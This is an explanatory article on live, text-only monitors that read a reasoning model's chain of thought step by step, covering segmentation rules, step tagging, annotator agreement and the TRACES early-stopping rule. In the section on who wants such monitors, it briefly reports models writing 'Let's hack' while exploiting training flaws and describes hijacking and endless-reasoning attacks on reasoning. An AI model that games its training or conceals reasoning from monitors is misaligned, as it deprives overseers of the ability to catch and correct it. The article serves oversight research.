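# Live, text-only monitoring of reasoning steps in large reasoning models

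## What a live, text-only monitor is and what it needs

A large reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers a question. A live, text-only monitor is a second program that reads this reasoning as the model writes it, without access to the model's internal computation. The monitor can label each part of the reasoning by what it does, check it for errors, or estimate whether the whole attempt is going wrong. It can then stop the model or alert a person before an answer appears. Researchers and companies build such monitors to cut the cost of reasoning, catch mistakes and attacks early, and oversee how AI systems behave.

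### How a reasoning model writes

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it takes in the question and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks one, and adds it to the text. An ordinary chat model starts on its answer immediately, whereas a reasoning model first writes in a scratchpad. As the software developer Ronacher pointed out in August 2026, the scratchpad is plain text that the model generates in the same way as its answer. In GPT-OSS, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, one marker opens the "analysis" and another opens the final answer.

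The *trace*, which many authors call the chain of thought, is the full text of the scratchpad for one question. It can be very long, because the model restates the problem, tries an approach, checks intermediate results and often abandons the approach for another. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens and advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 for the reasoning and the answer together.

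Reasoning models also write so much down because of their architecture. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which pass the text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Information moves up the stack and can return to the bottom only as a token that the model writes and then reads on the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning has to pass at some point through the written trace, which serves as working memory. A reader of the trace can therefore hope to learn something about how the model reached its answer.

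The argument depends on the model's architecture, which is changing. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI built its Astra model partly with "looped" layers, which process the same material several times before the model writes anything. Part of Astra's reasoning never becomes text, so a text-only monitor cannot read it.

### What the monitor may read

A monitor has to act partway through a trace, which can be 10,000 tokens long, so it works on smaller segments called *steps*. A step is usually a paragraph that ends with a blank line. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) splits the text wherever a chosen delimiter occurs, in this case the blank line. This gives a sequence of steps s₁, s₂, …, s_T. The *prefix* at step i is everything from s₁ through sᵢ.

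A live monitor is then a function of the question q and the prefix:

m(q, s₁, …, sᵢ)

A live monitor has to return its judgement before step i+1 exists. *Post-hoc analysis*, by contrast, starts when the trace is complete, so its input is q, s₁, …, s_T and usually the final answer. LCoT2Tree, for example, converts a finished trace into a tree to study how its lines of thought branch. The later steps are valuable evidence because reasoning models often make a slip and correct it soon afterwards. Post-hoc analysis can take that correction into account, while a live monitor has to judge the slip before the correction appears.

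A monitor is live if it sees only the steps written so far, so researchers can run one on a stored trace by revealing the trace one step at a time. Much of the experimental work uses stored traces. For example, Belkhiter and colleagues let their models finish, then applied TRACES, a system for labelling steps and stopping early, to the saved output.

The function also leaves out the model's *internals*, meaning its weights (the numbers fixed in training), its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and the probabilities it assigns to candidate tokens. Other monitors use these. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that takes activations as input. DEER and EAT are methods for stopping a model early. DEER uses the model's confidence and EAT uses the spread of its token probabilities, so Belkhiter and colleagues class both as "white-box" methods. A text-only monitor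 lacks this evidence, but its builder can move it from one model to another without access to the internals of either, and a person who doubts a verdict can read the same words that the monitor read.

### Three questions about the same step

People ask a monitor for quite different things, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

One of the monitor's tasks is to name the kind of step by assigning a *tag* from a fixed list, such as "problem restatement" or "verification". A tag describes the work a step does, not how well the step does it.

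A monitor can also judge whether the step is sound. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) requires each step to be logically coherent with the problem's conditions and all earlier steps. The monitor therefore has to compare the step with the question and the prefix, since correct arithmetic can still rest on a misreading of the problem.

Finally, a monitor can estimate the probability that a run will end badly, given the question and the prefix. Somebody first has to define a bad ending, which may be a wrong answer, a loop that never ends or a harmful action. Nobody can check the forecast until the run is over.

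An invented example shows how the answers differ. The question is, "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left?"

| Step | Text of the trace | Kind of step | Sound? | Heading for a wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 trays of 12 rolls make 6 × 12 = 72 rolls. | Calculation | Yes | Unlikely |
| 2 | She sold 50, and 72 − 50 = 22, so 22 are left. | Calculation | Yes | Unlikely |
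| 3 | Let me check. 22 + 50 = 62, but there were 72 rolls. | Verification | No | Open |
| 4 | No, 22 + 50 = 72. The check works, so the answer is 22. | Verification | Yes | No |

At step 3 the tag "verification" is correct, but the step is unsound because 22 + 50 is 72. The outcome is still open, since the model may add again and keep its correct answer, as it does here, or use the faulty sum and change 22 to 32. Three monitors could reasonably respond differently at this point. One that reads tags to save computation would treat the check as a sign that the model already has its answer, and might stop it there with the correct answer, 22. An error checker would flag the error. A forecaster might reasonably wait for one more step.

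A run can also fail when every step is true. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly halves 48 to get 24, then keeps checking the result by doubling 24 and halving 48, without ever finishing. They count such loops as unsafe reasoning, along with false steps, so their notion of safety covers part of the second question and part of the third. Accuracy figures for two monitors are comparable only if the figures concern the same question.

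### Who wants such a monitor

The most immediate use is to save money and time. Providers charge for reasoning tokens as output, and Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* says that customers pay for them even when they never see the text. Much of this text comes after the useful work is done. Belkhiter and colleagues found that, on traces that ended in a correct answer, the model had reached that answer within the first third of its steps on average. A monitor that recognises when the model has reached its answer can trigger *early stopping*, which ends the reasoning before the model would. This can lower the customer's bill. According to Alibaba Cloud's *流式輸出* ("Streaming output"), customers who interrupt a request pay only for the output tokens that the model produced before the server received the order to stop.

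Operators of AI services have a second reason, which is to catch an early error before it can corrupt the steps that build on it. Attackers cause some errors deliberately. Wang and colleagues describe hijacking attacks, which plant a false premise or a crafted step so that the reasoning leads to the attacker's conclusion, and denial-of-service attacks, which push a model into endless reasoning to run up the bill. A filter on the final answer is a poor defence against either, because a hijacked answer may look harmless and an endless run may never produce an answer to inspect. Wang and colleagues built the Reasoning Safety Monitor to catch such errors. It reads each step as it arrives and interrupts the model at the first one it classifies as unsafe.

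AI developers want monitors for oversight as well. Standard training for a reasoning model rewards the final result and does not directly reward or penalize the trace. Korbak and colleagues argue that the trace may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave. Models that exploited a flaw in their training task have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in the trace. A monitor that detects signs of misbehavior in time can block the action, replace it with a safer one or pass the case to a person. OpenAI uses such monitors and calls preserving their usefulness "a core goal of the research program". Researchers disagree about how much a trace reliably reveals.

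### Raw traces and summaries

All of these uses require the *raw trace*, the words the model itself generates, as it generates them. The surest way to get it is to run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on one's own machines. The operator then sees every token as it appears and can stop the program at any time. Belkhiter and colleagues worked only with open models, including QwQ-32B and two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, because many closed models, such as OpenAI's o3, returned summaries instead of traces. Their measurements therefore describe open models of modest size.

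In late 2026 the large American services still withhold the raw text of their models' reasoning. Anthropic says of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 that "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." By default these models return an empty field, but customers can request a summary. OpenAI also provides summaries on request and does not expose the reasoning tokens, according to its guide to GPT-5.5. Vercel, a cloud company that relays requests to OpenAI, lists a summary option for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.5, describes summaries that arrive in instalments while the model is working. Customers of Grok 4.7 receive summaries and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, according to SpaceXSI's guide *Reasoning*, updated in November 2026.

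Several other companies do send the reasoning itself. Moonshot AI returns Kimi K3.1 Pro's reasoning in a separate field, which streams before the answer. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes the same setup for the company's V4 models. Neither company calls the field's contents raw, so a cautious user might still prefer to run the downloadable weights. Alibaba Cloud's *Deep thinking*, from December 2025, documents the same field for Qwen models, including commercial ones. Mistral returns "a full thinking chunk" before the answer when a customer sets Mistral Medium 3.5 to high effort.

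Even a streamed summary is a poor substitute for the raw reasoning. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, which is meant to preserve the key ideas. The paragraph breaks therefore come from the summariser, and a monitor that counts steps or follows their order would be measuring the structure of the summary instead of the reasoning. A summariser that keeps the key ideas is also likely to drop an arithmetic slip that the model corrected two lines later, or the tenth repetition of the same check. Customers can hardly test for such losses. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, notes that outsiders have few tools for judging how faithful a summary is to the trace behind it.

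The companies have a commercial reason to withhold traces. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company encrypts Claude's reasoning to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic has also closed some ways around the encryption, and several of its recent models may refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer. Korbak and colleagues give a safety argument for withholding traces, warning that publication could push developers to train them to look respectable, which might destroy their value as evidence. The group doesn't recommend for or against publication. When traces are withheld, a closed model's own developer can still monitor them in raw form, but outside customers and researchers have to work with models that expose theirs.

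Even a service that exposes the trace sends it in fragments rather than steps. In a sample stream from Alibaba Cloud, the first three fragments of reasoning are "Hmm", a comma and "the user". The monitor has to join these fragments and identify where each step ends.

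## Splitting the stream into steps and labelling each one

A monitor needs a splitting rule to tell when a step is complete and can be labelled. The rule determines how long the monitor waits and how much text the labeller receives.

### Steps as the text between delimiters

Belkhiter and colleagues define steps by position. The model's output is a sequence of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, and α is the delimiter. The places where α occurs, together with the start and end of the output, give a list of positions r₀, r₁, …, r_T, with r₀ = 1 and r_T = n. Step i is the text between two neighbouring positions:

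sᵢ = y[rᵢ₋₁ : rᵢ], for i = 1, …, T

Taken literally, this puts each delimiter into two steps. The accompanying algorithm avoids the overlap. It adds each new token to a buffer, and when the buffer ends with α, it stores the contents as a finished step and starts a new buffer. Each delimiter therefore belongs only to the step before it, and the last step ends when the output does.

Checking the buffered text for a blank line is safer than looking for one particular token, because a provider may send the blank line's two newline characters in separate fragments or attach them to a full stop.

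The definition also determines the monitor's delay. If the model makes a mistake at position j in step i, the monitor has to wait for another rᵢ − j tokens before it can judge the complete step. Shorter steps reduce the wait, but the monitor then has to judge more steps, each containing less text.

### Where to cut

The table compares the main splitting rules.

| A step ends at | Longest wait for a verdict | Typical bad cut | Works from text alone? |
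|---|---|---|---|
| The end of a sentence | One sentence | One derivation becomes several steps | Yes |
| A blank line | No limit | An equation loses the sentence that introduces it | Yes |
| A blank line or 512 tokens | 512 tokens | The cap falls in mid-sentence | Yes |
| A cue word, such as "wait" | No limit | "Wait" appears in its ordinary sense | Yes |
| A marker that the model writes | No limit | The model omits or misplaces a marker | Yes, but the model may need retraining |
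| A peak in the model's uncertainty | Depends on the method; some need the whole trace | The cut falls between two equations | No |

Sentences are the finest of these units, and they suit prose better than mathematics. Belkhiter and colleagues decided against them because one mathematical step often takes several sentences. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) compared sentence boundaries with blank lines on 100 traces, labelling each piece by the mental process it expressed. Splitting at blank lines produced an average of 111.7 pieces per trace, and 73.2% of the pieces contained a single process. Splitting at sentence boundaries raised these figures to 182.3 and 89.0%. In the study's full collection, which was easier to split, 82.2% of the blank-line pieces contained one process, about 16% contained two and 2% contained more. A monitor that gives each blank-line piece one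 label would therefore miss part of what happens in roughly 18% of them.

Blank lines are nevertheless the usual choice. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites as precedent PRM800K, a large dataset of solutions whose newline-separated steps people graded one by one. It also concedes that researchers have done little to validate any splitting method. The known problems come mostly from layout. *StepWiser* (2025) describes a model that puts blank lines before and after an equation, which separates the equation from its explanation. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) deals with this by cutting at a blank line only if the text before it ends in a full stop, exclamation mark or question mark. This rule keeps code and multi-line algebra together, but it would make a live monitor wait longer, since a page of bare equations would count as one step.

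Another remedy is to merge very short pieces with their neighbours, as *Thought-Aware KV Cache Compaction for Reasoning via Adaptive Attention Matching* (2026) does in a system for compressing a model's working memory. A live monitor that did the same would have to hold each short piece until the next one arrived.

Models also differ in how often they leave a blank line. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) analysed only chains of reasoning with at least two steps. Its splitting rule excluded no chains from one model and 14.0% of the chains from another. In one sample of 14 excluded chains, 13 had fewer than two blank-line units, but all 14 had enough steps when split at single newlines. A rule that works for one model can therefore give a monitor almost no steps to count in another model's reasoning.

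Wang and colleagues' Reasoning Safety Monitor checks a piece of text as soon as it ends in a separator such as a blank line or, if none appears, reaches a limit such as 512 tokens. A 512-token limit is more than ten times the average step length in the traces that Belkhiter and colleagues studied, so it should seldom apply to ordinary mathematics. The limit is more important for runaway output and deliberate attacks, where a model might write thousands of tokens without a break.

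Cue words follow the content more closely than layout does. Reasoning models often write "wait" or "hmm" when they change direction. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a simple detector that compares the latest tokens with a list of trigger strings. *LYNX* (Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues, 2025) uses "hmm", "wait" and "alternatively" as the only points at which it may stop a model, although a probe on the model's activations makes the decision. Because a cue word opens a new step, the monitor can detect the end of a step only when the next one begins, which may never happen if the model doesn't change direction. Ordinary uses of these words also cause false splits, for example in a problem about how long a passenger has to wait for a train.

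Longer lists of markers can match a careful reader's divisions fairly well. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a test on 545 traces from a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-5 Mini's segmentation as the reference. The rule-based parser matched it on 91.5% of pieces. Almost all the errors were missed cuts (8.4%), and fewer than 0.1% of the pieces were too small, partly because the parser merges fragments shorter than 100 characters. The researchers had to compile a separate marker list for each model, and they did not test coding tasks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, combined newlines, transition markers and sentence ends. They compared the result with manually annotated traces, which is a more independent test, and obtained an F1 score of 0.87. (F1 runs from 0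 to 1 and falls with both missed and spurious boundaries.)

### Asking the model to mark its own steps

A model can also mark the boundaries itself. The easiest way is to ask for markers in the prompt, but Belkhiter and colleagues consider this unreliable because models have not been trained to do it and the extra instructions can cause mistakes. *StepWiser* instead trains the reasoning model to mark boundaries. It has a language model divide sample solutions into coherent chunks according to written rules, then fine-tunes the reasoning model on the divided solutions. The reasoning model then marks its own chunks as it writes, and produces far fewer of them than a blank-line rule would.

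Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, trained models to write markers in their reasoning. An "answer" marker introduces the model's current best answer, and a "continue" or "stop" marker then shows whether more reasoning follows. To create training examples, the researchers split existing traces into steps at blank lines, cut them off after each step, and made the model answer immediately. They inserted each answer that differed from the previous one into the trace, then fine-tuned the model on the edited text. A monitor can find the markers with a plain text search.

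Prompting and reinforcement learning had both failed to produce this behaviour. The models tended to fixate on any answer already in their reasoning. Cui and colleagues gave an untrained model 100 partial traces, each containing an early answer and the reasoning that had led another model to revise it. It repeated the early answer 73% of the time. Fine-tuning worked, but versions from early and late in training performed worse than the original model, while those in between did as well or better. The chosen version of Qwen3-8B scored 69.2% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 62.5% before fine-tuning.

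Fewer decision points also made it easier to train a monitor. Cui and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a small model when to stop the reasoning. Training quickly broke down when the small model had to decide after every blank-line step, but progressed when it decided only at "answer" markers. They ran this experiment with one random seed, so the difference needs confirmation. A reasoning model that pursues a hopeless approach without changing its answer writes no new marker, so the monitor has no chance to stop it. Adding the markers also requires retraining the reasoning model, which customers of closed services can't do.

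### Splitting by uncertainty

Entropy-based methods look for places where the model was unsure what to write next. If the model assigns probability p(v) to each possible next token v, the entropy at that point is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. H is near zero when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. *EntroCoT* (2026) treats peaks in H as junctions in the argument. It divides a completed trace into three equal parts and selects high-entropy positions spread across them. A live monitor cannot do this because the trace's final length is not yet known. Splitting the trace at each peak as it occurs would avoid this problem, but would still require the model's token probabilities. Entropy-based cuts are also not always better. Belkhiter and colleagues criticise one such method for often separating equations that belong together.

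### How many steps there are

Belkhiter and colleagues counted the steps, separated by blank lines, that three open models produced on five benchmarks. Steps averaged 28 to 46 tokens. Their figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 14 billion parameters (14B), show how the counts vary with the task.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Tokens per step | Steps per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
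| GSM8K | School word problems | 36.6 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | 35.9 | 64.6 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 34.3 | 94.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 39.0 | 186.5 |
| AIME 2022–24 | Harder competition mathematics | 27.7 | 469.3 |

Harder questions lead to more steps. The number of steps grows more than thirtyfold from GSM8K to AIME, while the average step gets slightly shorter. The number and length of steps also depend on the model. On GSM8K, QwQ-32B takes about 40 steps of 46 tokens each, while the 14B model takes 14 steps of 37. On a typical AIME problem, a monitor has to make about 469 judgements, and each new step adds about 28 tokens of text for it to use.

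### From open-ended labels to a small classifier

A tagger is a function φ that gives each step one tag τ from a fixed list:

φ(sᵢ) = τᵢ

It takes only the step itself as input, without the question or any earlier step. This makes it fast and simple but leaves it without context.

To build a list of tags, Belkhiter and colleagues first collected 100 traces from QwQ-32B and an 8B model derived from DeepSeek-R1, on MATH500 problems covering all five levels of difficulty. The traces contained 6,897 steps. The researchers numbered the steps in each trace and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to suggest a label for each one, without giving it a list to choose from. It suggested 162 different labels for the 8B model's steps and 179 for QwQ-32B's.

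The researchers then merged similar labels by hand into a list of 13 tags, which they call ReasonType. For example, "Value Substitution", "Application of Formula" and "Calculation" all became Formula Substitution. Some of the boundaries between tags are debatable. They put "Confirmation" under Verification when it described the 8B model's steps, but under Self-Talk when it described QwQ-32B's.

GPT-4o-mini then assigned one of the tags to each step in a much larger collection of traces. This took almost a second per step, so the researchers used its labels to train a faster model for live use. They chose BERT, an older language model with 110 million parameters that is well suited to sorting short texts into categories. The training steps came from the 14B model's work on 1,000 MATH500 problems and 40 GPQA-Diamond questions. BERT went through them 15 times, in batches of 16.

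Thirteen categories are hard to learn when some of them hardly ever occur. In a companion paper, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Tagging Early-Stopping*, trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of seven tags. The weakest was the one for heuristics, which make up less than 1.5% of the labels. For TRACES the group trained a single classifier with three classes:

- *constructive*: Problem Re-statement and Definition Recall
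- *evaluative*: Verification and Final Conclusion
- *other*: the remaining nine tags

The researchers chose these four tags because their frequency changes clearly once the model has reached the correct answer, and the TRACES stopping rule depends on that change. The classes are narrower than their names suggest. For example, substituting numbers into a formula and rearranging an equation both count as "other", although they are surely part of constructing an answer.

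### The thirteen tags

The examples in this table are invented and all concern the question, "What is the sum of the first 20 odd numbers?" The broader groups come from a six-label version of ReasonType that Belkhiter and colleagues also tested.

| Tag | Broader group | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem Re-statement | Setup | We need the sum of the first 20 odd numbers. | Constructive |
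| Context Repetition | Setup | Again, there are 20 of them. | Other |
| Definition Recall | Setup | The k-th odd number is 2k − 1. | Constructive |
| Formula Substitution | Manipulation | For k = 20 that is 2 × 20 − 1 = 39. | Other |
| Symbolic Transformation | Manipulation | n(1 + 2n − 1)/2 simplifies to n². | Other |
| Edge Case | Analysis | If n = 1, the sum is just 1. | Other |
| Pattern Recognition | Analysis | The sums go 1, 4, 9, 16, which are all squares. | Other |
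| Exploration | Meta-reasoning | Alternatively, I could pair the first number with the last. | Other |
| Interpretation | Meta-reasoning | So the sum is the number of dots in a 20-by-20 grid. | Other |
| Self-Talk | Meta-reasoning | Hmm, let me think about how to start. | Other |
| Verification | Checking | Let me check: 10 pairs of 40 make 400. | Evaluative |
| Heuristic / Intuition | Checking | The numbers average about 20, so expect roughly 400. | Other |
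| Final Conclusion | End | The sum is 400. | Evaluative |

### Tagging a trace by hand

Tags are less tidy in use than isolated examples suggest. Here is another invented trace, split at its blank lines, with the tags a careful reader might give it. The question is, "A rectangle has perimeter 20 and area 24. How long is its longer side?"

| Step | Text | Tag | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Okay, I need the longer side of a rectangle with perimeter 20 and area 24. | Problem Re-statement | Constructive |
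| 2 | The perimeter is twice the sum of the two sides, so: | Definition Recall | Constructive |
| 3 | 2(a + b) = 20, which means a + b = 10 | Formula Substitution or Symbolic Transformation | Other |
| 4 | I could solve a quadratic, or just try pairs. 3 and 7 give 21, and 4 and 6 give 24. | Exploration | Other |
| 5 | Wait, let me double-check the perimeter: | Verification | Evaluative |
| 6 | 2(4 + 6) = 20 | Verification | Evaluative |
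| 7 | The problem asks for a rectangle with perimeter 20 and area 24, and 4 by 6 gives both. | Problem Re-statement or Verification | Constructive or evaluative |
| 8 | So the longer side is 6. | Final Conclusion | Evaluative |

Steps 3 and 7 each fit two tags. For step 3, the choice makes no difference to TRACES because both tags belong to "other". Step 7 restates the problem to check the answer, so it fits a constructive tag and an evaluative one equally well. The constructive tag would count as evidence that the model is still building its answer, and the evaluative tag as evidence that it has moved on to checking. Splitting by sentence would not help, because the restating and the checking happen in the same sentence.

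Step 6 has a different problem. Step 5 makes clear that the equation is a check, but the tagger receives only the text of step 6, and "2(4 + 6) = 20" on its own looks like Formula Substitution. As in the *StepWiser* example, the blank line has separated the equation from the words that explain it.

The companion paper gives three examples of Verification steps that show the same mixture. One begins with "Wait, let me double-check" and is easy to recognise. Another reaches the conclusion that a graph has two vertical asymptotes before raising the possibility of checking it, so it could also be labelled Final Conclusion. The last works through every non-empty subset of {1, 2, 3} and looks like an ordinary calculation until it compares the total with a formula.

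### Do the annotators agree?

GPT-4o-mini produced every label in the training data, so the classifier can be only as good as those labels. To test GPT-4o-mini's labelling, Belkhiter and colleagues had it tag 1,000 steps from the 14B model's MATH500 traces five times each. They did the same with the larger GPT-4o and two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B.

They measured agreement with two versions of a statistic called kappa. Raw agreement can mislead when some tags are much more common than others, because two annotators who both wrote "Verification" most of the time would often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and corrects for this:

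κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of steps on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned tags at random at its usual frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two sets of labels. For each step, it computes the share of annotation pairs that match. Five runs give ten pairs, so if four runs label a step Verification and one labels it Self-Talk, six of the ten pairs match. The average of these shares over all steps replaces p_o, and p_e comes from the overall frequency of each tag.

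Fleiss' kappa across GPT-4o-mini's five runs was 0.780, and Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o was 0.601. For example, if chance agreement were 20%, a kappa of 0.601 would mean that the two models chose the same tag for about 68% of the steps.

The 0.780 means that GPT-4o-mini labels steps fairly consistently, but not necessarily correctly. A model that labelled every check as a calculation in all five runs would still score well. The comparison with GPT-4o is more informative because it uses each model's most consistent label across its five runs, which removes much of the random variation. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly systematic, with the two models differing on where one tag ends and another begins. This would be expected if many steps resemble step 7 above.

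Agreement was lower still between GPT-4o-mini and models from other developers, with a kappa of 0.457 for Llama and 0.392 for Mixtral. Belkhiter and colleagues attribute this to smaller models being worse at annotating, and Mixtral was indeed less consistent with itself, at 0.587. But Llama's self-consistency was 0.722, not far below GPT-4o-mini's, and its labels still often differed from GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o may agree more closely partly because the same company trained both.

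Only a study with human annotators could settle which model is more accurate, and Belkhiter and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run one. Nobody knows, therefore, how often people would agree with GPT-4o-mini's tags or with one another.

### Do the labels follow the text?

The researchers also checked whether the labels are consistently related to the wording of the steps. They trained yes-or-no classifiers for Verification, Exploration and Self-Talk, once with GPT-4o-mini's labels and once with the same labels shuffled. Shuffling keeps the number of positive examples the same but removes any link between a step and its label.

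*Precision* is the share of flagged steps that really have the tag, and *recall* is the share of steps with the tag that the classifier flags. With the original labels, precision and recall averaged over the positive and negative classes were between 0.76 and 0.90. After shuffling, precision and recall for the positive class were between 0.00 and 0.06.

GPT-4o-mini's labels thus reflect something that a small model can learn from the text. The control rules out only random labels, so a scheme that labelled every step by its first word would also pass the test easily.

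### How well the classifier copies them

Belkhiter and colleagues report the three-class tagger's performance as *macro-F1*. For each class, the F1 score combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three classes' F1 scores, so the large "other" class counts no more than either of the two that the stopping rule uses. GPT-4o-mini's labels serve as the correct answers in every case, so a high score means that BERT's labels closely match GPT-4o-mini's.

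The classifier's macro-F1 was 0.82 to 0.83 on steps held out from the training material. Without retraining, it scored 0.76 to 0.88 on the 14B model's answers to other benchmarks and on traces from QwQ-32B and the 8B model. A classifier trained on one model's mathematics and science can evidently label school word problems and the work of related models about as well as it labels data like its training material.

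The group also tested whether the tags themselves suit other models by training new yes-or-no classifiers on traces from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and a 30B Qwen3 model. Macro-F1 for individual tags ranged from 0.63 to 0.98. The low scores came mainly from Exploration, which accounts for only about 1% of the labels. Because the classifiers were trained and tested on traces from the same models, their scores are weak evidence of how well a ready-made tagger would work on an unfamiliar one.

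Answering that question requires the original classifier, which Belkhiter and colleagues also ran on three models released in 2025. The F1 scores for each class are below.

| Model | Benchmark | Other | Constructive | Evaluative | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
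| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MATH500 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Macro-F1 now lies between 0.69 and 0.81. The paper's text gives the range as 0.73 to 0.81, which leaves out the lowest result. "Other" remains the easiest class for all three models, and they score lower on the two classes that TRACES relies on.

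The weakest result is the evaluative F1 of 0.50 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond. If precision and recall were equal, half of the steps the tagger labelled evaluative would belong to another class, and it would miss half of the steps that are evaluative. The problem is not visible in overall accuracy, because the tagger still classifies 77% of this model's GPQA steps correctly, the same share as on MATH500.

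Unfamiliar subject matter probably does not explain the drop, since the classifier had trained on GPQA questions. Model size and architecture do not explain it either. Qwen3-8B has the same architecture and scores 0.75 on the same benchmark. The two models differ in their training, which probably changed how they phrase their checks. Surprisingly, the classifier did worse on this DeepSeek derivative than on Qwen3-8B, even though it had learned from another model derived from DeepSeek-R1. An operator who switches models, even to a closely related one, would have to label a fresh sample of steps and check the evaluative score separately.

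## Using step labels to follow the reasoning and stop it early

Tags can guide early stopping only if the mix of tags changes when the model reaches its answer. To test this, Belkhiter and colleagues located that moment in each trace and compared the steps before and after it.

### When the correct answer first appears

They located it by *answer forcing*, which means interrupting a model and prompting it to state its current best answer. They did this after every step and compared each forced answer with the known solution. The *ideal stopping step* is the first step after which the forced answer is correct:

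i* = min { i : the answer forced after s₁, …, sᵢ is correct }

For a trace that ends in a wrong answer, the ideal stopping step, i*, is defined as the last step. A live monitor can't compute i* because it has no answer key, so i* serves only as a benchmark for rules that must estimate when to stop.

On average, i* falls within the first third of a correct trace. For most of the models and benchmarks, the two constructive tags (Problem Re-statement and Definition Recall) are common before i* and rare afterwards, while the two evaluative tags (Verification and Final Conclusion) are rare before i* and common afterwards.

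Belkhiter and colleagues followed the forced answers through whole traces and found that the answer changes often before the turning point i* and still changes after it, though less often. Accuracy peaks at i* and then drops, because the model sometimes abandons a correct answer for a while before returning to it. A monitor that stops the model during one of these lapses gets a wrong answer from a trace that would have ended correctly.

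Evaluative steps are an even less reliable sign of an answer on harder problems, because the model also checks intermediate results. On the easiest MATH500 problems, the 8B DeepSeek model wrote an average of 0.25 evaluative steps before i* and 10.3 after it. On the hardest, it wrote 4.4 before and 19.6 after. The share of evaluative steps that came before i* therefore rose from about 2% to 18%.

### The stopping rule

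TRACES keeps a running count of constructive steps, cᵢ, and evaluative steps, eᵢ, and ignores all the others. After step i it computes the ratio

Rᵢ = cᵢ / (cᵢ + eᵢ)

If the model starts with constructive steps, R stays at 1 until the first evaluative step, then falls as checks accumulate. The operator chooses a threshold δ. To avoid reacting to a single stray check, TRACES stops the model only when R has been at or below δ for five steps in a row. It then forces an answer, allowing up to 100 more tokens.

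Here is an invented trace with δ = 0.6, where C, E and O stand for constructive, evaluative and other.

| Step | Class | Constructive so far | Evaluative so far | R | Steps in a row at or below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | C | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | O | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | C | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | E | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 6 | E | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 1 |
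| 7 | E | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 8 | O | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 9 | E | 3 | 4 | 0.43 | 4 |
| 10 | E | 3 | 5 | 0.38 | 5 (stop) |

R first falls to 0.6 or below at step 6, and the model stops at step 10. Step 8 changes neither count but is still one of the five steps. This calculation follows the published formula, but the published algorithm requires R to be strictly below δ, so it would start counting at step 7 and stop at step 11.

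Rearranging the condition R ≤ δ shows how many evaluative steps the rule needs:

e ≥ c × (1 − δ) / δ

At δ = 0.9, one check for every nine constructive steps is enough. At δ = 0.5, the model needs as many checks as constructive steps, and at δ = 0.4 it needs three checks for every two constructive steps. A higher threshold therefore stops the model earlier. Because R covers the whole trace, it responds more slowly after many constructive steps. With δ = 0.5, a model that has written 40 constructive steps has to write 40 checks before the five-step count can begin. Belkhiter and colleagues suggest that detecting sudden drops in R might work better than using a fixed threshold.

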